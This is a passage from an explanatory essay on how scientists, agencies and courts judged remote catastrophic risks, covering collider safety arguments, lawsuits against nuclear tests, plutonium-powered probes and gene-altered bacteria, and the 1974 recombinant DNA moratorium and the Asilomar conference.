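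Nobody at either laboratory had decided beforehand how small the risk needed to be. Compton, according to Pearl Buck, had set a numerical limit. Kent tried to derive one from British rules on nuclear waste, which allowed at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing about five people. Applied to six billion deaths, the same standard requires a probability well below 10^-15 a year, or about 10^-22 if future generations are counted. Some people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven instead discussed an "asteroid test", which would accept any risk smaller than that of natural extinction by an asteroid, roughly 10^-9 a year. The main bound from Dar and colleagues would narrowly have failed this test. Kent also saw no reason why one unavoidable danger should justify adding another.

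Kent acknowledged that his standards leave out the benefits of the research. Physics might some day save a great many lives, which could in principle justify a small risk of catastrophe. But nobody had defended RHIC on those grounds.

### Is theory enough?

The physicists' main reply was that they had never needed the bounds. Busza and colleagues wrote that a disaster could happen only if several independent and robust theoretical arguments were all wrong. Kent allowed that this position might be defensible but said Brookhaven had originally made a different case. That is slightly unfair, because the first version already stated that theory alone would exclude the danger. But it also offered cosmic rays as "ample reassurance", the claim Kent had refuted.

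In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent accepted that flaws in the bounds do not weaken the theoretical arguments. But a serious mistake in the theory could also undermine the bounds, because deriving a bound requires assumptions about how strangelets form, how fast they move and how long they last. The bounds therefore provide less independent protection against such a mistake than they seem to.

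Any argument from our own survival faces a further objection. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that observers will always find that their planet has survived so far, even in a universe where planets are often destroyed. This bias matters most for vacuum decay, which leaves nobody to record it, and much less for supernovae, because we would be alive to see distant stars explode. Tegmark and Bostrom used the ages of planets and stars to derive a bound free of this bias, and put the risk from accelerators below 10^-12 a year. Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that their reasoning contained a fundamental error, because if disasters strike at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving a given period does not depend on when it formed.

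The theoretical case against strangelets became much stronger once RHIC was running. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues report in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) that RHIC's collisions produced particles in the proportions expected from a furnace at 1.6 trillion degrees, and they compare the chance of a strangelet forming there to that of an ice cube forming in a furnace. Searches at RHIC found no strangelets. In 2003, when RHIC was already running, Kent argued that more theoretical work before the full experiment, perhaps with cautious preliminary tests, could almost certainly have lowered the bounds on the risk a great deal. RHIC's results suggest that he was right about the value of experiments.

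### Closing the gap for the LHC

CERN needed those results because Dar and colleagues had warned that their supernova argument would be about 53,000 times weaker for the LHC, whose lead nuclei would collide at much higher energies. That implies only that the risk was below about one in a thousand for ten years of similar running. Ellis and colleagues, whom CERN had asked to update a 2003 safety study, relied on RHIC's measurements instead. The LHC's collisions would be at least as hot as RHIC's and their matter more thinly spread, so strangelets should be even less likely to form.

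By the time of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), black holes had become the main worry. According to Einstein's theory of gravity, the LHC could not make any. But in some speculative theories, space has extra dimensions and gravity becomes much stronger over very short distances, so two colliding protons might form a microscopic black hole. Stephen Hawking had predicted that black holes give off radiation and evaporate, which would make one this small vanish almost instantly. Physicists broadly accepted his prediction, but nobody had observed the radiation.

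Cosmic rays energetic enough to match the LHC have hit the Earth more than 3 × 10^22 times, the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. But if Hawking was wrong and black holes do not evaporate, the Earth's survival is not enough to show that the LHC is safe, because the argument has the same gap that Dar and colleagues had found for strangelets. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be travelling at nearly the speed of light and might pass straight through the Earth, while one made at the LHC might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it.

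Giddings and Mangano (2008) argued in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* that most black holes made by colliding quarks would carry an electric charge. Electrical forces would stop a charged black hole inside the Earth or the Sun however fast it started, so if such black holes were dangerous, neither body would still be here. The argument fails only for black holes that are both stable and neutral. To become neutral, a black hole would have to shed its charge by a process that depends on much the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation. If Hawking was wrong, black holes would probably keep their charge, and the Earth's survival would be evidence of safety after all.

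For neutral black holes, Giddings and Mangano needed to consider objects denser than the Earth. White dwarfs and neutron stars, the remnants of dead stars, are dense enough to stop even a neutral black hole moving at nearly the speed of light. The black hole would then consume the star, yet astronomers know of such stars that are at least a billion years old.

The growth rate of a trapped black hole depends on the distance at which the extra dimensions begin to strengthen gravity. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would take longer than the solar system has left to do any harm. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes from cosmic rays would already have destroyed the old stars. The two ranges overlap, so the Earth is safe whatever the distance is. Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest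 in the stars, and concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

### When the safety argument might be wrong

Ord and colleagues praised this layered structure because each argument partly makes up for the loss if the one before it fails, but they did not think it was sufficient. Under their formula, the total risk is at least the chance that the safety argument is flawed multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is flawed.

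Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the LHC. With a world population of 6.5 billion, the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, must be below about 1.5 × 10^-7. If only one safety argument in 10,000 of this quality has a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues did not see how anyone could claim it was that low without further argument, though they stressed that the numbers were illustrative. They concluded that the LHC's safety report should not be the final word.

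A safety argument can be wrong in its underlying theory, the model built on that theory or the arithmetic. The supernova argument of Dar and colleagues has about 30 steps, and a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance that something is wrong. Two papers on collider risk contained numerical errors, though neither error affects the conclusion. Kent's paper overstated the panel's weakest numerical bound by a factor of two until he corrected it in 2015. Busza and colleagues calculated how close RHIC's collisions would come to forming a black hole, on a scale where 1 means that one forms. They printed 10^-22, but their inputs give about 10^-33.

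That suggests an answer to Ord and colleagues, at least for black holes. A mistake about white dwarfs would endanger people only if the LHC also made black holes, which requires extra dimensions, and if those black holes were stable, neutral and quick to grow. Given these conditions, a figure below 0.15% seems fairly modest. It would be harder to defend if a single misunderstanding of basic physics could invalidate several of the arguments at once, and nobody knows how to calculate the probability of that.

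### Who should do the checking?

Opponents took both colliders to court. In his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, the federal appeals judge Richard Posner instead proposed a federal board with the power to forbid research that posed an undue risk to human survival. He complained that Brookhaven's reviewers had strong motives to see the experiments go ahead. He also cited the Italian physicist Francesco Calogero, who had suggested that Brookhaven appoint a "blue team" to assess the danger objectively and a "red team" to try in earnest to prove that the experiments were dangerous. Ord and colleagues later recommended the same arrangement.

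Kapusta defended the panel by saying that, as far as he knew, its two experimentalists had never belonged to the same collaboration and its two theorists had not written a paper together before the review. He added that physicists relish challenging one another's work. These points show that the reviewers were independent of one another, but Posner had complained that they were not independent of the project. All four had research funding from the Department of Energy, which also paid for RHIC. Sandweiss had led a search for strangelets at another Brookhaven accelerator, which also made him one of the few people properly qualified to judge the question.

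CERN's 2008 review was no more independent. Four of the group's five members worked in CERN's theory division, and one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, had co-written the black hole analysis that the group relied on.

Insiders found real weaknesses. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz all had posts at CERN when they exposed the gap in the argument from the Moon. But only outsiders pointed out that the bounds were not reassuring. Busza and colleagues thanked Wagner, whose letter had started the affair, and Kent for correspondence about strangelets that decay too soon. Kent, whose work had some support from CERN, wanted institutions to agree on an acceptable risk in advance and to bring people with no stake in an experiment into the debate long before the experiment was ready. By the time Marburger appointed his panel, Brookhaven had already built RHIC and was planning to start the experiments that autumn.

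## Have courts stopped projects because of a remote chance of disaster?

Opponents sued to stop a nuclear test, several plutonium-powered spacecraft and both colliders, but all of those projects went ahead. The one clear success came in 1984, when a federal judge in Washington temporarily blocked the first planned outdoor release of genetically altered bacteria. Most of the American cases relied on the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), which requires a federal agency to publish an environmental impact statement before any major action that might significantly affect the environment. A judge can stop an agency that has skipped this study or done it badly, but once the agency has done it properly, it may go ahead even if the predicted effects are terrible.

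### A bomb under an Alaskan island

In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission planned to explode a five-megaton warhead deep under Amchitka, in the Aleutian Islands. A statement in the Congressional Record called the site one of the most seismically unstable regions on Earth. Opponents feared that the test, named Cannikin, would leak radiation or set off an earthquake and a tsunami. Conservation groups sued, arguing that the Commission's impact statement was inadequate. The case seems to have proceeded without an agreed estimate of the probability of these harms.

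Judge George Hart ruled for the government on 30 August after a short hearing. He gave no written reasons, and he halted the process by which the plaintiffs could obtain evidence. The Environmental Law Reporter (1971) suggested that this delay may have lost them the case. An appeals court reversed his ruling on 5 October, only a month before the test, holding that officials had to hear responsible scientific opinion that disagreed with the agency's. On 3 November, in *The Committee for Nuclear Responsibility, Inc. v. Seaborg* (1971), the appeals judges had substantial doubt that the impact statement was adequate but still refused to stop the test. They considered the issue too complex to resolve in the time left, and thought the possible harm to national security and foreign policy from postponing it outweighed the evidence of environmental danger.

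The Supreme Court heard the case on the morning of Saturday 6 November, the day of the test, and refused an injunction by four votes to three. The dissenters in *Committee for Nuclear Responsibility v. Schlesinger* (1971) objected that there was a substantial question about whether the test was legal. They did not claim that it was too dangerous. The Commission exploded the bomb a few hours later. The explosion shook the ground like a large earthquake but did not set off a major natural earthquake or a tsunami.

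### Plutonium in space

Spacecraft that travel far from the Sun often get their electricity from the heat of decaying plutonium-238. People who inhale fine particles of it may develop cancer, though it can't explode like a bomb. In 1964 an American satellite failed to reach orbit, and its generator burned up as designed, scattering 2.2 pounds of plutonium around the world. NASA later used casings meant to survive a launch accident. But the Galileo probe to Jupiter and the Cassini probe to Saturn had to swing close to Earth to gain speed, and a mistake could have sent them into the atmosphere fast enough to vaporize the fuel.

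In September 1989, three groups sued to stop the launch of the Galileo probe. Carl Sagan (1989), an astronomer who worked on the mission and also supported one of the groups suing, gave the odds in *Galileo*. Engineers at the laboratory in charge of the probe put the chance of accidental re-entry at one in two million, and re-entry might cause about a thousand cancers over fifty years, or perhaps none. If every cancer were fatal, the expected number of deaths would be 0.0005, which would meet even Kent's demand for a figure well below one. Sagan favoured launching but found the decision agonizing, partly because officials had so often played down nuclear dangers.

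Judge Oliver Gasch refused to delay Galileo's launch, and an appeals panel upheld his decision on 16 October, according to *Courts allow NASA to launch Atlantis* (1989), an Associated Press report in the University Daily Kansan. Galileo left two days later. The following year Gasch also refused to delay Ulysses, a probe to the Sun's poles. The groups had failed to show that a launch accident could contaminate much of the East Coast, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Judge Clears Discovery for Takeoff Today* (1990), and the government said a delay would cost $350 million.

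Cassini carried 72.3 pounds of plutonium, about 50% more than Galileo. NASA put the chance of re-entry during the swing past Earth below one in a million and predicted about 5,000 extra cancer deaths if it happened. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* cites much higher estimates from outside scientists: 200,000 deaths from the physicist Michio Kaku, up to a million from the biologist John Gofman and 40 million from the radiological physicist Ernest Sternglass. At odds of one in a million, expected deaths ranged from 0.005 using NASA's estimate to 40 using Sternglass's.

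In *Hawaii County Green Party v. Clinton* (1997), Judge David Ezra of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii did not try to settle that dispute, writing that he could not second-guess NASA's expertise. He could ask only whether the agency had taken a "hard look" at the risks and the alternatives, and he found that it had. He also weighed the harm on each side. A delay would cost NASA a million dollars a day and leave a fuelled rocket on the pad. NASA put the risk of cancer deaths at one in 100,000 for a launch-pad accident and one in a million for re-entry. The plaintiffs had sued only six days before the planned launch, although NASA had finished its studies by August.

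The ruling is easy to defend if NASA's figures were right, but the plaintiffs disputed them, and one figure soon looked very weak. NASA had put the chance of a software error sending Cassini off course at three in a trillion. Cassini passed the Earth safely in August 1999. Weeks later NASA lost another probe, the Mars Climate Orbiter, which burned up in the Martian atmosphere because some of its software used English instead of metric units. The orbiter was supposed to fly close to Mars, so its loss doesn't show how likely Cassini was to go off course, but it does make NASA's estimate of three in a trillion hard to believe.

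### The collider suits

Walter Wagner, whose letter to *Scientific American* had started the argument over RHIC, sued in San Francisco in 1999 and in New York in 2000 to stop the collider. He feared that it could destroy the Earth. The only evidence available on the odds was the bounds physicists had calculated, which were disputed. The astronomer H. Kimball Hansen said in an affidavit that the argument from supernovae was "wholly faulty". No judge ruled on whether he was right. In San Francisco the government invoked sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue it without its consent, but the court never decided whether the rule applied. The New York court dismissed the second suit because of the first.

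In 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii over the Large Hadron Collider, which the United States had helped to pay for. The judge held that the American contribution did not make the collider a major federal action under the National Environmental Policy Act, and wrote that policy disagreements belonged in the political process. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010 because a speculative fear of future harm did not give Wagner the right to sue. Winning might not have stopped the collider anyway, since an American judge had no power over CERN.

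European courts also rejected attempts to stop the LHC. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency request to halt it in August 2008. In February 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court turned down a complaint from a German citizen who wanted her government to intervene at CERN. The judges held that she had to give a coherent account of how the experiments could cause a disaster, and that a general distrust of physics was not enough. The size of the feared harm did not excuse her, they reasoned, because otherwise people could block any research by inventing a terrible enough warning. Price gave much the same answer to the mugger's argument. The ruling does not settle how a court should treat a coherent account that most experts reject.

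### The bacteria that had to wait

Common bacteria on leaves make a protein that helps frost form. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, of the University of California at Berkeley, removed the gene for this protein and planned to spray a plot of potatoes with the altered bacteria, which they hoped would crowd out the ordinary kind. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which oversaw such work under the federal gene-splicing guidelines, approved the trial in 1983. The Foundation on Economic Trends, led by the campaigner Jeremy Rifkin, sued. Critics feared the bacteria would spread and disrupt ecosystems or even rainfall, since the ordinary kind may help ice form in clouds. No one seems to have given the court a probability for this danger, either.

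Judge John Sirica blocked the trial in May 1984 and barred NIH from approving any other outdoor release. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), an appeals court upheld the block on the trial but lifted the wider ban. It found that NIH had not adequately assessed whether it needed to write an environmental impact statement. For example, NIH had dealt with the possible spread of the bacteria in a single sentence. The court required a proper assessment before the trial could proceed, but not proof of safety. NIH would have to write a full impact statement only if the assessment showed a need for one.

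Meanwhile, a company called Advanced Genetic Sciences asked the Environmental Protection Agency for permission to run a similar trial. Rifkin's foundation challenged the permit and lost in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). The agency then suspended the permit after learning that the company had already injected the bacteria into trees on its roof. On 24 April 1987, nearly three years after Sirica's order, the company sprayed a strawberry patch in Brentwood, California. The Berkeley team began its potato trial five days later, and none of the feared harms followed.

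The appeals judges in the Cannikin and bacteria cases both doubted that the agency had studied the danger properly, yet they stopped only the potato trial. The evidence for a disaster was thin in both cases, so it can hardly explain the difference. Postponing the potato trial set a university back by some growing seasons, whereas the government argued that postponing Cannikin would damage national security, and the judges in that case had three days to decide. The judge in the Cassini case also gave great weight to the harm from delay, though he found no fault in NASA's study. If judges reason like this, they are least likely to intervene in the largest and most expensive projects, some of which may also be the most dangerous.

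### Would judges do better than agencies?

The law professor Eric Johnson argues in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* that agencies should not be the final judges of the dangers of their own experiments. Congress wrote the two main laws on suing federal agencies in 1946, before agencies ran giant experiments. The Administrative Procedure Act deals mostly with how agencies regulate other people. The Federal Tort Claims Act exempts decisions that involve policy judgement, and it lets victims claim damages but not prevent an injury, so it would not help if a disaster left no survivors.

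Johnson doubts that agency staff can judge such dangers fairly, even though a disaster would kill them too. Their work brings them discoveries and advances their careers, while everyone else shares the risk. His example is the astronaut Mike Mullane, who stayed on the shuttle's upper deck to watch re-entry instead of sitting by the escape hatch, where he was supposed to be ready to help the crew bail out. The view may have been worth the extra risk to Mullane, but his crewmates bore the risk as well. Johnson adds that agencies try to protect their own survival, and that experts, like other people, tend to neglect unfamiliar dangers. Another example is Compton, who in 1942 let Fermi build the first nuclear reactor under a football stand in Chicago without asking the university's president, because he expected the president to refuse and was sure that refusing would be wrong.

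Johnson wants courts to review a narrow class of hazards in which a small trigger could cause catastrophic, irreversible harm. Congress could authorize lawsuits over these hazards, but he thinks judges could also allow them by reading existing law more broadly. Judges have no stake in the experiment, and they can force an agency to hand over documents, which might have mattered in the Galileo case. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Beverly Hills Youth Plays Key Role in Launch Battle*, a 19-year-old congressional intern swore that a NASA official had told him a safety report would stay classified until the launch was approved, so that the public could not influence the decision. The official denied saying this.

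Courts have stopped private companies over unlikely accidents. In 1946 an appeals court forbade a coal company to remove the pillars holding up its mine, because the ground might sink and derail a train on the tracks above. The judges accepted that such an accident was unlikely. The case is a useful precedent, but everyone understood how a mine could collapse, and a derailment would have been far smaller than a catastrophe.

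Many judges think they are the wrong people to decide. In 1987 a federal appeals court rejected claims from people exposed to radiation from atmospheric nuclear tests, and wrote that a court would be "ill-equipped" to evaluate the officials' safety judgements. It also feared that re-examining those judgements would hamper future tests. A judge who stops a useful project over a mistaken warning also does harm. Most of Johnson's evidence shows that agencies may judge badly, not that judges would do better. Judges, too, may find it hard to take an unprecedented disaster seriously.

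Johnson replies in *The Black Hole Case* that judges need not master the science. They can ask how new the theory is, how many steps the argument has, how well similar assurances have held up and whether the reviewers had something to lose. The answers help a judge estimate one term in Ord and colleagues' formula, the chance that a safety argument is flawed. They help much less with the chance of disaster if it is flawed, and a judge needs both. Suppose Ezra had put the chance that NASA's navigation analysis was badly wrong at one in 1,000, and the chance of re-entry in that case at one in 100. This would have added one in 100,000 to the risk, or 0.05 expected deaths on NASA's estimate of the health effects and 400 on Sternglass's. The case would still have depended on a medical dispute that he had no good way to settle. He could, however, have made NASA explain why it considered software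 errors so unlikely and compared its answer with the record of earlier spacecraft, though no such record exists for strange matter.

Timing is a problem whoever is right about judges' abilities. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court generally has to wait until an agency's decision is final. According to Ezra, NASA's decision on Cassini became final in mid-August 1997, two months before the launch and after the government had spent about $3.3 billion. An outside regulator could step in much earlier. In the 1990s, studies by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees commercial reactors, recommended that the commission also regulate the Department of Energy's facilities, to end the department's conflict of interest in regulating itself. The effort stalled, and the department still regulated itself when Johnson wrote in 2016.

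## Why did biologists pause gene splicing in 1974, and why did they resume?

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 a committee of American biologists asked colleagues everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment with it, because nobody knew whether the new combinations might spread cancer or drug-resistant infections. Biologists resumed most of the work seven months later, after agreeing on stricter containment for experiments that seemed riskier. The biologists had no estimates of the risk, unlike the collider physicists, who could argue over bounds on it. They also had the most to lose from a delay, since the experiments they stopped were their own.

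### Berg's virus

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, wanted to use a virus to carry new genes into animal cells. He chose SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. A great many people had already received it through some contaminated early polio vaccine, with no sign of extra cancers. In 1971 his group planned to join SV40 DNA to genes from *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg's student Janet Mertz wanted to find out whether the combined DNA could also multiply inside *E. coli*.

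Mertz described the plan that June at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher there, telephoned Berg to object. If the altered bacteria escaped and settled in people's intestines, they might spread tumour genes through the population. Nobody estimated the probability, but some of those involved feared a catastrophe. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) quotes Mertz as saying she did not want to create "a monster that killed a million people".

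Berg was indignant at first, but that autumn he postponed putting the hybrid into bacteria, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by the man who directed NIH from 1975 to 1981. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* states that Berg never planned that step, which is hard to reconcile with what Mertz told Pollack. His group still joined the DNA in a test tube and published the method in *Biochemical Method for Inserting New Genetic Information into DNA* (Jackson, Symons and Berg, 1972).

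That method was laborious. An enzyme called EcoRI made joining DNA much easier. It cuts DNA at a particular sequence and leaves a short single strand hanging from each end. Any two pieces cut this way have matching ends and stick together, even if they came from different organisms. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, used EcoRI to join two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can copy and pass to one another. Each plasmid carried resistance to a different antibiotic, and *E. coli* took up the combined ring. Soon afterwards, Cohen and others put toad genes into *E. coli*, as he recounts in *The Manipulation of Genes*.

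### A request with no law behind it

Boyer described the plasmid work in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small annual meeting in New Hampshire. Two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked for a discussion of the hazards, and those still present on the last morning voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. In the letter, the conference's chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), warned that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public, and asked for a committee to study the problem.

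The Academy turned to Berg, who met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. By then other scientists were requesting plasmids for the kind of tumour-virus experiment he had given up. "I was really shocked," he told Time in *Doomsday*. Berg recalled the geneticist Norton Zinder saying that if they had any guts, they would tell people not to do these experiments.

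They did so in a public letter that July. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists to defer two types of work:

- making plasmids that could give bacteria toxins or antibiotic resistance they did not already have, or new combinations of resistance not found in nature
- linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA that can copy itself

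The biologists also urged caution, but not a halt, in joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA. They admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that worthwhile experiments might be lost. The deferral was to last until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading.

No law required scientists to observe the moratorium, but the National Library of Medicine describes it as "universally observed". David Baltimore of MIT, who had signed the letter, set aside polio studies that used gene splicing. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, stopped plasmid experiments already under way and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing that some of the restrictions should be tighter. In France, a government research agency imposed a similar moratorium when it reviewed grants, so scientists there had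 less choice.

The promise of a conference early the next year must have made compliance easier, since scientists were giving up only months of work. It also helped that Cohen and Boyer had signed. According to an account Fredrickson repeats, Cohen learned that no plasmid expert had attended Berg's meeting, feared that the committee would restrict his field unfairly, and threatened to write his own letter before Berg invited him to join.

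### Matching containment to hazard

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975, but they could not agree on which experiments were dangerous. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut infections, asked one panel how many of them had handled germs that could cause epidemics, and they admitted they had too little experience. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the July letter but now wanted to end the moratorium, and Maxine Singer demanded to know what had changed in six months.

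Biologists had learned almost nothing new about the danger, and the experiments most likely to reveal it were often the ones they had stopped. A proposal to rank experiments by how dangerous they might be, with stricter precautions for the more dangerous ones, let them agree to resume despite not knowing the risk. On the third evening of the conference, a panel of lawyers gave them another reason to agree by describing the lawsuits and government controls that could follow an accident.

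The organisers stayed up that night writing a proposal. The next morning, an overwhelming majority backed the statement that work should proceed with appropriate safeguards and that "the pause is over". Four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, opposed the full document. Cohen said he could not support it without seeing the final wording. The published version, the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Brenner and colleagues, 1975), set out four levels of containment.

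| Estimated risk | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, cabinets for work that creates a fine mist | Copying toad DNA in bacteria |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs inside, weakened bacteria | Copying DNA from mammals or tumour viruses in bacteria |
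| High | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated exhaust air, rigorously tested bacteria | Making a virulent human pathogen resistant to another useful drug |

Some work remained off limits: copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products. But both types of experiment that the 1974 letter had stopped could now resume in some form.

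The weakened bacteria were the main innovation. Airlocks and filters can fail, and people make mistakes, so the British biologist Sydney Brenner urged his colleagues to use organisms that would die outside the laboratory, an approach called biological containment. Curtiss built a strain of *E. coli* that needed a cell-wall ingredient the gut does not adequately supply, and bile killed it. Researchers could also cripple the plasmid or virus carrying the new DNA so that it would not move into a hardier host.

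NIH's new advisory committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the day after the meeting. On 23 June 1976 NIH issued full guidelines, which combined four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, with three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. At EK2, only about one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. Ten millilitres of dense culture can hold ten billion bacteria, so a spill of that size might still leave about a hundred survivors. EK3 also required researchers to test the bacteria by feeding them to animals.

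NIH paid for most of this research and could withdraw its money from anyone who broke the rules, so a voluntary promise had become a condition of funding. The pause ended before the strongest safeguards existed. The Asilomar statement predicted safer bacteria "in the near future", but Curtiss's strain was not ready until 1976. Experiments that required that strain had to wait, while others went ahead.

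Scientists also had personal reasons to resume. The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) reported that Stanford's biochemists held more than $1.4 million in NIH grants for recombinant DNA projects. It quoted Wallace Rowe, a virologist on the NIH advisory committee, on what the technique meant to young geneticists: "You're dead if you don't do it."

### Cambridge stops the work again

Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Mayor Alfred Vellucci opened a public hearing on the research the evening NIH issued its guidelines, and the hearing ran until one in the morning. Two weeks later the city council voted for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed laboratories with stricter containment, which it then extended.

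Some objections were practical. In The Harvard Crimson's *Should Recombinant DNA Work End* (1976), one Harvard opponent noted that every level of containment required insect control, but his building was infested with ants nobody could get rid of.

The council appointed a review board of residents, among them a nun, an engineer and a community activist. They visited laboratories, listened to more than 100 hours of testimony and staged a debate between Baltimore and George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research. The board recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines and adding regular inspections and a local biohazards committee. In February 1977 the council unanimously made these rules law.

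Critics of the collider reviews wanted people with no stake in the research to judge its safety. Cambridge had residents do this for gene splicing, and they reached much the same conclusion as the biologists. Their agreement is decent evidence that the NIH rules were more than a cover for professional interests, although the residents depended on experts for their facts.

### Testing the feared accident

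Some evidence on *E. coli* was available early. At Asilomar, Anderson and his colleague William Smith reported that K-12, the laboratory strain, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. They had tested its survival in people who swallowed it. In 1977, participants at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that there was no serious risk of K-12 turning into a dangerous gut pathogen.

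Rowe and Malcolm Martin at NIH tested Pollack's fear more directly. They used polyoma, a mouse virus related to SV40 that also causes tumours in rodents. Mice catch it very easily and then produce antibodies, so a blood test can reveal even a mild infection. Under maximum containment, they and their colleagues put the virus's complete DNA into weakened *E. coli*. They gave the living bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection and later checked the animals' blood. Mice that received bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not become infected.

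They also put the DNA into a phage, a virus that attacks bacteria. Phages with two copies of the polyoma DNA joined end to end could infect mice when injected, though far less readily than polyoma itself. So there was some danger, but it required an injection and an unusual arrangement of DNA, and every form of the hybrid was much safer than the ordinary virus researchers already handled. The experiment could not show that every virus or host would behave the same way, and it did not test whether someone could deliberately make a weapon.

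NIH first relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978, chiefly for work with *E. coli*, a few months before Rowe and Martin's team published its full results in March 1979. In January 1980, NIH moved nearly all experiments to the lowest containment level. Berg had drafted a letter in 1978 citing more than 250 studies with no sign of harm but never published it. By then Congress was losing interest in regulating the field. Members had introduced 16 bills, including one from Senator Edward Kennedy for a national commission with a nonscientist majority, but none became law.

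### Restraint, overreaction or self-protection?

Watson came to regard the moratorium as an embarrassment, calling it "a silly emotional response" and comparing it to the rush to build fallout shelters in the early 1960s. But at a safety meeting in January 1973, when a colleague suggested that controlling cancer might be worth five or ten deaths, Watson objected that the people who died might have no connection to the research.

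Fredrickson rightly insists that Asilomar be judged by what people knew at the time, not by the later absence of disasters. But Anderson's criticism holds even by that standard. He thought the meeting had too few people experienced with infectious disease, and such experts could have offered some reassurance about K-12 in 1974. They could have offered much less about tumour viruses, so a seven-month delay in that work seems a small loss. The rules that followed lasted for years and were a greater burden, so Watson has a better case against those.

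A harsher reading is that biologists restrained themselves so that others would not restrain them. Berg chose the scientists at Asilomar. The activist group Science for the People asked in an open letter for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say, but the conference did not formally discuss the letter. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by GMWatch (2025), observed that the meeting excluded human genetic intervention and possible abuses of the research, and so dealt with "the means, not the ends". The historian Susan Wright, quoted in Biosafety Now's *Spineless again*, argued that the exclusions were essential to the organisers' purpose, which was to support voluntary controls that NIH had already decided on.

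Biological weapons now look like the Asilomar conference's most serious omission. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, notes the absence of Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against such weapons and would have understood the threat. Five Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly building a weapons programme that would use the new genetics. The conference probably couldn't have stopped that programme, and a wider agenda might have prevented any agreement on laboratory safety. But the rules covered only accidents, and people could easily mistake them for an answer to the whole problem.

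The biologists' concern for safety is hard to separate from their wish to avoid outside control. Berg gave up an experiment in 1971, when no regulator was threatening him, which is difficult to explain as a defence of his profession's independence. By 1977 he was fighting legislation all over the country. He seems to have sincerely worried about safety and also strongly disliked outside control.

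Assessments for the fiftieth anniversary in 2025 were similarly divided. Baltimore told Distillations that "things would have been a lot worse" without the scientists' action. In *Taking responsibility* (2025), Hurlbut argued that self-regulation may protect scientists' autonomy for a while but eventually creates distrust. The historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser, in a chapter of *Realizing the Promise and Minimizing the Perils of AI for Science* (2025), edited by Jamieson, Kearney and Mazza, treated Asilomar as a small part of a longer negotiation. They credited Cambridge's public debate with building trust and noted that the city then became a centre of the biotechnology industry. The rules clearly didn't drive companies away, though Harvard and MIT gave them other reasons to come.

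More than 300 people attended an anniversary summit at Asilomar that February. According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, they included policymakers, social scientists and artists, and biological weapons were on the agenda this time. The French campaign group Inf'OGM reported that the participants failed to agree on a joint statement. They instead produced 27 separate appeals, which Rice University published in *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. One man interviewed by Michigan Public (2025) found it hard to imagine another meeting like the original, because the tools have become cheap and widely available. In 1974 Berg could reach most of the people able to do the experiments with a letter to a few journals, and most of the Americans among them depended on a single funder.

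## What did the pauses on making viruses more dangerous achieve?

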